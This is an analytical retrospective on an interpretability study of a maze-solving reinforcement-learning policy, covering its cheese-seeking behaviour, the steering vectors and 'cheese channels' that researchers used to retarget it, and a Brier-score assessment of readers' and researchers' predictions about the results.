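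The fourth distance in the table, from the decision square to the training region, was not a reliable predictor of the mouse's choice. The team had expected the mouse to be less likely to go for the cheese when this distance was large, and was puzzled when the March regression gave the opposite sign. Used alone, the distance has the expected sign but predicts worse than always guessing "cheese". The team called the March result a statistical artifact in reply to the reader's warning.

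That verdict may be premature. Another commenter explained the unexpected sign by suggesting that the mouse is less likely to go to the corner when the walk there is longer, and so more likely to take the cheese. The six-factor regression supports this. It gives the walking distance from the cheese to the top-right tile a coefficient of +1.142. This distance includes the walk from the cheese to the decision square, which the regression holds fixed, so the positive coefficient suggests that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is far away. The sign is negative when the distance is used alone, which could easily be because a long total walk often also means a long walk to the cheese.

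### How solid is the effect of straight-line distance?

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most for shard theory, because a policy that tracked only discounted reward would ignore it. In the March post, Mini and colleagues listed its effect among their main results. The later evidence is less clear. Dropping this distance from the three-factor regression lowers the accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, and dropping the walking distance lowers it to 81.9%, so each adds little once the other is known. When the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance did not help in some of the regressions. Turner's team reported this in a comment in April, but the October paper says only that the conclusions held on a second dataset.

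Results were also mixed across the other networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. Mini and colleagues ran the three-factor regression on the networks for n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for walking distance to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the top right were negative in all thirteen networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, exactly zero in three and positive in one. Straight-line distance had its strongest effect in the n = 5 network, which the team had chosen to study.

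Regressions alone do not show that a distance causes the mouse's choice. To test the walking distance, the team also compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different walks to the cheese. The network was far less likely to head for the cheese in the maze with the longer walk. Mini and colleagues have "strong confidence" that the walking distance matters and suspect, more cautiously, that the straight-line distance does too.

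### Subtracting the cheese

Turner had the team's first idea for editing the network, and it worked. He ran the network twice with the mouse on its starting tile, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. To get the cheese vector, he subtracted the second run's activations from the first's at a layer about halfway through the network.

The team explains this with an imaginary network that has only two activations at the layer. Suppose they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Later, the mouse is somewhere else in the maze, and the activations there are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the network computes its next move from these values. The real vector has 32,768 entries, and the team subtracted the same vector wherever the mouse was in that maze. In symbols, the edited activations with the mouse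 on tile s are

A′(s) = A(s) + α · [A(start, cheese) − A(start, no cheese)]

with α = −1 for subtraction.

On the starting tile, subtracting the difference that the cheese makes leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, as in (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). But the team also used the vector on every other tile, where it wasn't guaranteed to work because the mouse's new position might have changed how the network responds to the cheese.

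The subtraction may still come close to erasing the cheese, because the layer is convolutional and each activation depends on a limited patch of the image. If an activation's patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse nor its starting tile, moving the mouse makes no difference and the subtraction gives exactly the no-cheese value. If the patch does not contain the cheese, the vector's entry there is zero. Only activations whose patch contains the cheese together with the mouse or its starting tile can differ from their no-cheese values. A commenter argued that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would delete it from the picture, and that subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is mostly still decoding the image.

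The experiments mostly fit this reading. In the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, the mouse behaved just as it did when the team hid the cheese. In the maze with seed 7 it did not, so Mini and colleagues call hiding the cheese an important approximation but "not the whole story".

The team measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes by recording the probability of the first move towards the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered this probability substantially overall, and the few increases were so small that the team attributed them to noise. The mouse mostly headed for the top right instead.

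To test whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from seeking the cheese, the team added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector. These broke the policy and made it somewhat incoherent, whereas the mouse could still find its way after the team subtracted the cheese vector.

Next, the team tried the vector from one maze in other mazes. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same place, but did nothing in seed 3. A vector generally worked in a new maze if the cheese was within about two tiles of its old position. This fits Grietzer's earlier suggestion that the vector hides whatever cheese is at a particular place. His idea also explains why adding the vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese, since the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal may change nothing.

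Turner also tried the trick on the networks trained with other cheese regions. It worked for all that go out of their way for cheese, though less cleanly for n = 14. The n = 2 network rarely goes towards the cheese, so its result is ambiguous. The n = 1 network never does, so there was nothing to remove.

### Adding a pull to the corner

At the end of March 2023, Turner published a second vector, which strengthens the mouse's tendency to go to the top right corner. Grietzer had noticed that this tendency is stronger when an open path reaches the extreme corner of the grid. To make the vector, Turner ran the network on a maze with such a path added and on the original maze, and took the difference in activations at the same layer as before.

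Adding this vector in seed 0 sends the mouse all the way to the corner instead of into the dead end. Across the same 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that it raised the probability of the first move towards the corner. Subtracting the vector did not lower that probability, and Turner could not explain why. In seed 0, half the vector had a minor effect, but twenty times the vector made the mouse much more likely to go down or left.

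The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, but one from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. In some small mazes, adding a vector had no effect. The two edits can also be combined. In one example, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The team was surprised that the two vectors did not interfere.

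Turner had already looked for further vectors in January and found none. The two published vectors are therefore the successes from a longer search, and they don't show that researchers can make a vector for everything the mouse might do.

### Channel 55

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations, so the team looked for a smaller part of the network that has the same effect. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of values that roughly maps onto the maze. Grietzer looked through the channels the vector affects and found that channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse sought the cheese slightly less in dozens of mazes, with no other visible change.

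The team moved the cheese around and found ten more channels whose positive values followed it, for a total of eleven "cheese channels". The team picked them by eye, so a stricter or looser standard could change the number.

Turner guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. To test this, the team clamped one activation, overwriting it with +5.5 each time the network chose a move. They had tuned that value by hand on seed 0. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that matched the clamped activation. Since 16 cells span the grid's 25 tiles, each cell covers about one and a half tiles in each direction, so the team could target a small area but not an exact tile.

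The edit changes about 0.003% of the layer's activations. In seed 0, it worked reliably in the top half of the maze and less well in the bottom half. Clamping channel 88 had much the same effect, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so the eleven cheese channels do not all carry exactly the same signal.

### Do the channels track only the cheese?

A channel may follow the cheese and still carry other information about the maze. The team tested for this by resampling, which replaces activations from one maze with those from another:

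1. Take a target maze and a second maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on the second maze and save the values of the eleven cheese channels.
3. Run it on the target maze, but overwrite those channels with the saved values.
4. Repeat this for every mouse position and measure how much the action probabilities change.
5. Do the same with a second maze that has the cheese somewhere else.

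If the channels carried only the cheese's position, using saved values from a maze with the cheese in the same place would change nothing, and using values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere would make the network act as if the cheese had moved. The table shows the average change in action probabilities over 30 mazes, with eleven other channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Same cheese position | Different cheese position |
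|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered for the cheese channels and hardly mattered for the others. But the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero, and it is higher than both figures for the other channels. Turner thought the results were "a bit weaker" than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

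The team offers two explanations. First, it may have picked channels that strongly influence the mouse's moves in general, in which case any replacement would have a larger effect. A small check supports this. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, compared with 0.06% both times for the randomly chosen channel 52. Second, the average counts every tile equally. The mouse has little to decide in a long corridor, so a large change at one fork can have little effect on an average that includes dozens of tiles where nothing changes.

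A measurement in the October paper avoids the second problem. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues checked how often the replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square. It did so in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is much clearer evidence that the channels mainly carry the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they also carry something else, which Mini and colleagues acknowledge. The paper gives no matching figure for other channels.

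In the March post, Mini and colleagues write that they do not "deeply understand" how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels.

### How far can one steer the mouse?

The March examples of retargeting were hand-picked or came from a few mazes. For the October paper, the team tried to send the mouse to every open tile in 100 mazes, after removing the cheese. They scored each attempt by the normalized path probability. For a target t steps from the start, this is

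P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where π₁ is the probability of the correct first move, and so on along the shortest path. The root makes long and short paths comparable, but it also means that P is not a success rate. Suppose the correct moves on a four-step path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The mouse then has only a 22% chance of walking straight to the target, yet P is 0.68.

On 13×13 mazes, the average move probability over all open tiles was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the eleven cheese channels, using a smaller value of +1.0. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1% of the time. Real paths vary widely around the average, and a mouse that takes a wrong turn can come back, so these figures do not determine how often it eventually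 reaches the target.

How well the edit works depends heavily on where the target lies. The unedited mouse usually heads up and to the right, so targets on the path from its start to the top-right corner are easy. With seven of the cheese channels edited, the average P was about 0.9 for targets on this path. It fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off the path and levelled off at around 0.2 for those further away. The unedited mouse also rarely visits tiles far from the path, so the team divided the edited P by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped everywhere, but far from the path it didn't help enough to make the mouse go reliably where the team wanted.

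P also falls as mazes get larger, which seems to contradict the team's earlier impression. In March, Turner wrote that the mouse tended to be less retargetable in smaller mazes. Both could be true, because most tiles in a small maze are close to the usual route. P can therefore be high with or without the edit, and the edit may make little visible difference.

Putting real cheese on the target tile worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude from this that the network must contain cheese-seeking circuits besides the ones that use the eleven channels.

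### Questions without a published answer

In March, the team said it looked forward to releasing Monte MacDiarmid's work on linear probes and Mini's work on how often the policy and value heads agree. Neither the March post nor the October paper reports these results, and neither describes a fine-tuning experiment. For several other questionnaire items, the team measured something close to the quantity asked about, but not the quantity itself.

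| Questionnaire item | What the March post and October paper report |
|---|---|
| Linear probes recover the cheese's position | No accuracy |
| The policy and value heads agree (three sets of positions) | No rates |
| Cheap fine-tuning gives a pure cheese-agent | No experiment |
| Fine-tuning is more promising than editing | No comparison |
| An edit cuts cheese-seeking by 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% and mostly spares the corner | Probabilities of the first move at decision squares, but not how often the edited mouse reaches the cheese or the corner |
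| Retargeting works in at least 75% of mazes | Average path probabilities, but no count of mazes |
| A substantial number of channels are trivially interpretable | Eleven cheese channels in one layer, but no count for the rest of the network |
| Goals are separable from maze skill | Examples of edited mice that navigate well, but no measurement |
| How the algorithm solves mazes | No full account |

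Turner told one reader that he had not run the statistics on retargeting. He roughly estimated that, in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

The last question in TurnTrout's appendix is whether the effect of walking distance is only luck. The regressions cannot settle this because they predict only whether the mouse reaches the cheese. The team also compared the network's move probabilities in two mazes. In the maze with the longer walk, the network was already less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, before the mouse could go wrong on the way. This is evidence that luck is not the whole explanation, though it comes from a single pair of mazes.

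## How did the readers' predictions fare?

In the invitation, TurnTrout promised that the team would later post its own answers in a retrospective. No retrospective seems to have appeared, so the verdicts in the table below are unofficial and are based on the March post and the October paper. "Disputed" means that the team published relevant results, but the verdict depends on how one reads the question. "Unanswered" means that the team published no measurement that would settle the question.

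| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit cuts cheese-seeking by 50% | True | After the team subtracts the cheese vector, the mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| … by 70%, 90% or 99% | Unanswered | No count of how often the edited mouse reaches the cheese |
| Linear probes find the cheese | Unanswered | No accuracy, though success seems likely |
| Team concludes: at least two sub-policies | True | The October paper names cheese and corner as distinct objectives |
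| Team concludes: fine-tuning beats editing | Disputed | The team reached no such conclusion, but it didn't compare the two |
| Cheap fine-tuning gives a pure cheese-agent | Unanswered | No experiment |
| Retargeting, at every limit | Disputed | Depends on "a range", the 75% condition and what counts as an activation |
| Single objective, several goals or something weirder | Disputed | The evidence counts against a simple single objective but doesn't separate the other two |
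| Some influences obviously interpretable | True | Moving one value in channel 55 moves the mouse |
| Many trivially interpretable channels | Disputed | Eleven of 128 in one layer may or may not be "substantial" |
| Goals separable from maze skill | Disputed | Good examples, no measurement |
| The two heads agree | Unanswered | No rates |

Without its appendix, the questionnaire asks for 34 probabilities. Only three of those claims look true with any confidence, and none is clearly false.

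The 50% edit is the least certain of the three. The unedited mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the March mazes with a decision square, so after a 50% cut the edited mouse could reach it in at most 34.6%. Mini and colleagues don't give that figure, but they write that the edited mouse ignores the cheese "most of the time" and heads for the top right instead, which also makes the corner condition easy to meet. A 99% cut would allow the mouse to reach the cheese in only 0.7% of mazes. Even a mouse that can't see the cheese makes random wrong turns, and reaching the cheese by accident in one maze out of a hundred would be enough to fail this level.

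The linear probes would probably have worked. Channel 55 tracks the cheese, so a sum of its values weighted by column should roughly increase as the cheese moves right. But the channel's grid is coarser than the maze, so a probe for the exact tile would need finer information than the channel's grid provides. All six people who answered gave probabilities between 60% and 80%, so a success would have improved all their scores.

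The three true claims give these Brier scores:

| | Edit cuts cheese-seeking by 50% | Two sub-policies | Interpretable influences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.01 | refused | 0.00 or 0.72 | 0.00 or 0.36 |
| C | – | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| F | – | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| G | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(B's two scores for the last claim belong to B's two readings of it.)

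G did very well here, mostly because G gave high probabilities to nearly every claim. Claims that start with "we can" are so hard to disprove that the claims that could be graded were mostly true ones. Someone who gave 95% to every claim would have averaged 0.0025 and beaten all six readers.

### Retargeting with one activation or eleven

Mini and colleagues retargeted the mouse by editing one of the layer's 32,768 activations in some experiments and eleven in others. The question set four limits, and which of them these edits meet depends on the denominator used to calculate the fraction edited.

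| What one counts | One edited | Eleven edited |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the layer | 0.003%, within the 0.01% limit | 0.034%, within the 0.1% limit |
| Activations in the whole network | Within the 0.01% limit | Almost certainly within the 0.01% limit |
| Channels in the layer | 0.8%, within the 1% limit | 8.6%, within the 10% limit |

For the second row, eleven activations are 0.01% of 110,000. Four layers of this size have more than 110,000 activations, and the network has fifteen convolutional layers. The third row matters because A thought the task would be far easier if each position in a channel counted separately.

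The standard for a successful edit is harder to determine. The posted version of the question requires success in at least 75% of random mazes, over "a range" of destinations. The paper's averages, 0.647 for one edited activation and 0.695 for eleven, don't show whether the edits met this threshold, because they are probabilities per move rather than the share of mazes in which an edit succeeded.

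The claim is probably true if "a range" means a handful of different places, since targets near the mouse's usual route are easy in most mazes, but false if it means nearly any tile, because the edits rarely work far from that route. There is almost no evidence on the share of mazes. In March, the team uploaded results for the first three random mazes it generated and described one as not very retargetable. Two successes out of three are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 99%.

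The choice of reading reverses the ranking of the forecasters. These are the scores at the 0.1% limit, which covers both edits if one counts activations in the layer:

| | Wording included the 75% condition | Credence (%) | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B | No | 60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | No | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| E | No | 62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
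| F | Yes | 30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| G | Yes | 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Ranking all six readers together makes little sense. The answers of B, C and E fit the loose reading better, and on that reading B and E did well and C did badly. A, F and G may have been right to doubt the stricter version.

### The far corners of very large mazes

D gave a 75% chance that the team would not find a way to edit under 10% of the activations so that the mouse would reach cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time. Stating a threshold should have made this forecast easier to grade.

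The only evidence on D is a rough guess that Turner gave under the March post by Mini and colleagues: 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with edits well within D's limit. Turner was answering a reader who had asked about sending the mouse to an empty corner while the cheese stayed at the top right, which is not quite D's prediction.

Even if one accepts Turner's guess, the verdict depends on the word "or". If success in either corner is enough, the 50% rate makes D wrong, with a score of 0.56. If the edit has to work in both corners, the 14% rate makes D right, with a score of 0.06. Pooling the two corners equally gives 32%, which makes D right by one percentage point. Turner's guess is much too rough to settle a one-point difference, and it ignores D's time limit. Turner also thought that adding the cheese vector might raise the rates, but that changes every activation in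 the layer and so breaks D's 10% limit, unless the limit is measured over the whole network.

D also gave 75% to the claim that the unedited mouse reaches cheese in these corners less than 33% of the time. Turner doesn't mention this prediction in his reply. The closest evidence is the team's plots of how often the mouse finds cheese at each offset from the top-right corner. Only large mazes have large offsets, so the outer parts of the plots are the relevant ones, but those parts have the least data. The sparsest 5×5 patch contains 35 mazes, so if the true rate were 33%, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The plots also have no time limit.

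D's remaining three forecasts are also unanswered. When the cheese is at the bottom left of a very large maze, the known influences conflict, because the cheese is close to the mouse's start, which should make the mouse more likely to reach it, but far from the top right, which should make that less likely.

### Several goals or something weirder?

The question about the network's goals shows how far a score can depend on the judge. Four people divided their full 100% among the three answers. If the right answer is several contextual goals, A's answer of 10%, 40% and 50% scores

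(0.10 − 0)² + (0.40 − 1)² + (0.50 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.62

The same sum for everyone, under each possible verdict, gives:

| | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| C | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| E | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| G | 0.07 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| A third on each answer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mini and colleagues would presumably choose several contextual goals, since that is their main conclusion. A judge could also argue for something weirder, since some runs end at neither the cheese nor the corner. C does best if the verdict is several contextual goals, and E does best if it is something weirder. Each does worse than someone who spread the probability evenly when the verdict favors the other. G is last on both verdicts, and wins easily only if a judge decides that one complicated objective explains everything.

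Hedging puts A second under both of the more likely verdicts. If a single objective is ruled out and a judge will choose several goals with probability w, A has the best expected score when w is between 35% and 55%. C has the best expected score when w is higher, and E does when w is lower.

B gave 99% to something weirder and 0.5% to a single objective, and wrote "depends on your definition" for several goals. With the missing 0.5% filled in, B's score is almost exactly 0 if the answer is something weirder, and 1.97 out of a possible 2 if it is several goals. The definition B complained about therefore affects B's score more than any other reader's.

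This one verdict can reorder the whole table. The next table adds the goals question to the three true claims. Its score is halved because the maximum score is 2 on a question with three possible answers but only 1 on a question with two.

| | Three true claims | With "several contextual goals" added | With "something weirder" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
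| E | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| G | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

If the answer is several goals, the four forecasters are nearly tied, with C slightly ahead. If the answer is something weirder, E is far ahead and C is last.

### The distances

E was the only person to answer the appendix in public, and E's predictions did fairly well. E gave 90% to the claim that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right tile is shorter. This was the strongest factor, so E scores 0.01. E also gave 70% to the claim that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has an effect. That is probably right too, though the evidence is less solid, and it scores 0.09.

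E gave probabilities of 32% to 40% to the four claims about how close the decision square is to the top right, and wrote that this distance "doesn't really matter". In the October analysis by Mini and colleagues, each of the four distances, used alone, predicts the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Marking all four claims false would give E scores between 0.10 and 0.16.

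E's most confident answer is the hardest to grade. E gave 92% to the claim that the mouse is likelier to take the cheese when the walk from the cheese to the top-right tile is shorter. The distance has the sign E expected when used alone but the opposite sign in the six-factor regression, so E's score is 0.01 by the first result and 0.85 by the second. Strictly, this is also one of the three appendix claims that have no answer.

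The result was similar for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, to which E gave 80%. This distance is the best single predictor in the October analysis, right for 77.5% of mazes. But it almost duplicates the distance from the cheese to the top-right tile, so the data can't show whether it has an effect of its own.

### What people foresaw and what they missed

The most common mistake was overestimating how large an edit was needed. Six people gave a median credence of 15% to retargeting the mouse by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. Editing one activation was enough to move the mouse a long way in many mazes. These people may still be right under the strict reading of the question, but their reasons often concerned the size of the edit rather than the number of mazes.

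G's answers show this most clearly. They rise from 1% at the lowest limit to 10%, 30% and 90% at the higher ones, so G put 80 points of probability on the necessary edit being between 0.1% and 10% of the activations. More editing helped much less than G expected. Mini and colleagues also tried replacing all 256 values in channel 55, and this worked about as well as changing one. Editing more channels did help. *Paper*, a summary of the October results (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), ranks editing all the cheese channels above editing a smaller "effective" set, and both above editing channel 55 alone. But even the larger set has only eleven channels, with one activation edited in each.

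Reader A thought retargeting was probably impossible but named the right method, guessing that if an early filter had a "cheese channel", editing it should be easy. One of A's doubts was whether the rest of the network would respond to a cheese signal in an unfamiliar part of the maze. The network does respond, but less reliably away from the usual route.

People also doubted that one could change the mouse's goal without damaging its ability to solve mazes, and four of the six gave this a probability of 30% or less. The examples suggest that they were too pessimistic. When the team moves the cheese signal in channel 55, the other ten cheese channels still mark the real cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that this conflict could have seriously degraded the mouse's navigation, but in their examples it didn't. B's estimate is more defensible because B gave 12% only for edits that do more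 than change where the network perceives the cheese, and most of the successful edits may do little more than that.

Readers B, E and G gave probabilities of 85% to 92% that the cheese's pull on the mouse could be cut by 50%, and they were right to be confident. All three also thought this would be easier than sending the mouse to a chosen place with a tiny edit, and the results support that.

The readers' descriptions of the mouse's behaviour were more accurate than many of their numerical predictions. Everyone who described the behaviour expected a pull towards the top right, although Langosco and colleagues had already published that result for related networks. C and E both made the less obvious prediction that the cheese would matter more when it was near the top right. E also expected an interpretable influence that would steer the mouse in some situations and not in others, "kind of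 like a shard", which is a good description of what happens when one edits channel 55.

A's guess that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter is the most interesting success, because a mouse that only counted steps would ignore it. The guess may not have been independent, since A had talked with the team, which had privately speculated about the effect. A was wrong to add that walking distance would not matter, since the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for straight-line distance. A also expected the mouse to go for any cheese within about five squares, but in at least one maze the mouse passes cheese three tiles away.

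Several people probably underestimated the mouse's interest in cheese. E thought the mouse would take the cheese only if it was reasonably close to the top-right tile, and G expected the mouse to go to the training region first. In the October data, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. Some of those mazes are small, so their cheese can't be very far from the corner. The overall rate also doesn't test E's more specific guess that the mouse would get the cheese less than 30% of the time in "the other two quadrants".

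### How many forecasts would calibration need?

There are too few predictions to show whether the readers were overconfident about some things and too cautious about others. Each person has at most three true claims and a disputed question about goals. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of three claims and all three come true. This happens 34% of the time if the forecaster is calibrated, and 73% of the time if such claims come true nine times in ten. Three successes are therefore only about twice as likely if the forecaster was too cautious.

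For claims with credence p, the number of independent outcomes that one needs to measure their success rate to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.7 and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 81. Checking a forecaster at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% with the same margin takes about 365 outcomes in total. Larger errors take fewer outcomes to detect. If claims given 90% really come true 70% of the time, about two dozen outcomes give a roughly 80% chance of noticing.

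These numbers assume that the outcomes are independent, and outcomes about one network are not. If its cheese signal had been spread over thousands of activations, then small retargeting edits, interpretable channels and separable goals would probably all have failed together. When every pair among n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. Twenty outcomes with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about four. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of further questions about the same mouse would ever be worth more than five independent ones. Recruiting more respondents doesn't help either, because they all face the same outcomes. If the linear probes had failed, all six people who answered that question would have looked overconfident at once. To learn whether interpretability researchers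 are calibrated, one would need their forecasts on many different networks, made before they had heard anything about the results.

A single outcome can discredit only a very extreme forecast. G's 80% for a single objective is not that extreme, since a well-calibrated person is wrong about such claims one time in five. But B gave only a 0.001% chance, or 1 in 100,000, that the network could be fine-tuned into a pure cheese-agent with a tenth of the original compute. If somebody did this, it would discredit B's forecast, although B could still argue that the agent was not a "pure" cheese-agent.

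## How did the researchers' own predictions fare?

Nobody outside the team can score its predictions as a set, because the team never published the full list. TurnTrout promised a retrospective, and on 11 March 2023 Mini and colleagues also wrote that they would "later put out a post reviewing our predictions". Neither post seems to exist. Among the posts that LessWrong lists as linking to TurnTrout's invitation, the only one whose title announces a verdict on shard theory is an April Fools' joke. The copies of the invitation and the March post on TurnTrout's own website omit both promises, perhaps because they were out of date.

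The team had its own reasons to want such a review. Turner told a reader of the March post that he would not have tried the project without shard theory, and that it seemed to have helped him reach the truth faster. But he had not yet worked out how much credit the theory deserved, and he thought a careful answer would depend on his "preregistered predictions and reasoning".

The only forecasts available are the handful that the team chose to mention. Someone who writes down forty forecasts that are no better than coin flips will still have about twenty correct ones to report. The team also reported several misses, so it didn't select only successes, but readers can't calculate its hit rate without the full list.

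| Expectation | Probability given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters, even at equal walking distance | None published | Probably right |
| A longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to take it | None published | Right |
| A decision square further from the 5×5 region makes the mouse less likely to take the cheese | None published | Opposite sign in March, unreliable later |
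| The network has at least a cheese goal and a top-right goal | None published | Right, but incomplete |
| Moving the positive values in channel 55 moves the mouse | Not booked | Right |
| Turner's first idea for a top-right vector works | 30% | It worked |
| The cheese vector works on at least 7 of the 14 other networks | 80% | It did |

### Expectations about the mouse

The first prediction is the most impressive. Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment, to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for walking distance. Mini and colleagues write that they predicted the effect using shard theory, but in the same passage they say they had "privately speculated" about it, which sounds weaker. If Turner gave the effect 55%, he scores 0.20, and if he gave it 90%, he scores 0.01. He published no number, so we can't tell whether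 this was a confident forecast or just an interesting idea. The effect is also less certain than it seemed in March, because it faded in some of the team's later regressions.

The effect of walking distance seemed obvious to the team in advance, so getting it right earns little.

The team's third expectation, also reasoned in the spirit of shard theory, was not borne out. Training rewarded the mouse for getting cheese near the top-right corner, so a mouse that has to choose far from that corner is in a less familiar situation and should be less drawn to the cheese. The March regression gave the opposite sign. If that was a statistical artifact, as Turner later thought, the data did not really test the expectation. If the mouse is simply less willing to walk to a distant corner, the expectation was wrong. A rule written down beforehand about which regression would count could have settled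 which explanation was right.

The cheese's distance from the top right had the strongest effect. When a reader asked why it mattered so much, a team member, probably Turner, replied that he was also "lightly surprised by the strength of the relationship".

The expectation of two goals did more damage than the wrong sign. Mini and colleagues had expected "(at least)" a top-right goal and a cheese goal. The "at least" makes this forecast compatible with the discovery of richer goals, so a judge would probably mark it correct. But until shortly before they published, it led them to treat mazes where the mouse settled somewhere else as exceptions. Writing down a prediction stops people from claiming afterwards that they expected something else, but not from explaining away results that don't fit. The invitation of 1 March asked readers about these same two sub-policies, so the team may still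 have been making this mistake when it wrote the questions.

There were probably more misses of this kind. In the March post's credits, the team praises Mini's vector fields because they "quickly dispelled mistaken ideas we had about behavioral tendencies". The post doesn't list those ideas, but it suggests that the team made its predictions before it generated most of the vector fields. If so, a list of the mistaken ideas would be more informative than guesses written after weeks of looking at the mouse.

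### Expectations about editing the network

Nobody recorded a prediction for the project's most striking result. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and he tried it straight away. Mini and colleagues write that, "in a fit of passion", he "failed to book predictions before finding out".

Turner's decision to run the test doesn't show that he expected it to succeed, because it took little effort and an experiment like that is worth running even if it will probably fail. He ran another such experiment a few weeks later, after somebody on the team objected that if adding and subtracting vectors was such a powerful method, they should have found more than one vector that worked in the maze. Turner agreed, and decided that he would become a lot more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He thought for five minutes, came up with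 the top-right vector and tried it, though he gave it only a 30% chance of working.

It worked, so that forecast scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. His low probability was reasonable, because he had looked for further vectors in January without success, and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who was also studying the mouse's attraction to the top right, had already searched for a top-right vector. Deciding beforehand what a failed search would mean was more useful than the probability, because otherwise he could have blamed a failed search on the maze and stayed optimistic about the method.

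Turner's best-designed forecast concerned the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had avoided looking at results from them so that he could test himself later. He then gave an 80% probability that the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously work" on at least 7 of the 14. He roughly meant that, in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector should substantially reduce the number of arrows in the vector field that point towards the cheese.

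The method worked on twelve of them, so the forecast scores 0.04.

Turner concluded that he had been "a bit too pessimistic". Whether he was depends on how strongly one expects the networks' results to be correlated. If the results were independent, an 80% chance of at least seven successes would imply about a 57% chance for each network, and twelve or more successes would happen only 2% or 3% of the time. But all fifteen networks have the same architecture and learned nearly the same task. A method that works on one will probably work on most of them, and a method that depends on a quirk of the first network may fail on nearly all the rest. Someone who reasoned this way could give 80% to "at least seven", expect about thirteen successes if the method worked at all, and have no reason to conclude afterwards that the prediction was too pessimistic.

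### Three credences that moved

The cheese vector also led Turner to make predictions about quite different systems. Mini and colleagues proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which holds that one can deeply change many of a model's safety-relevant properties, without retraining, by doing very simple arithmetic on its activations. For example, one could run a language model on a prompt that invites a nice reply and on another that doesn't, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the difference to its activations in later runs. This is a form of activation steering.

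Early in the project, Turner recorded his credences in three claims related to the conjecture. He revised them twice in the week before the March post came out. The figures are percentages.

| Claim | Early in the project | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering works on agents that play Atari games | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Steering does at least as well as an earlier "buzzsaw edit" | 70 | 40 | 60 |
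| Steering can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without gradient updates | 60 | 35 | 65 |

(A gradient update is a step of training.)

The buzzsaw edit comes from a study of CoinRun by Hilton and colleagues, who made small changes to the network that blinded the agent to particular objects in the game. They found those changes by optimization, whereas computing the cheese vector takes only a subtraction.

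On 4 March, Turner lowered the first and third credences because a few other vectors had not worked on the maze network. The delay is a little odd, since he had already failed to find more vectors in January. Perhaps he did not revisit the numbers until he was drafting the post.

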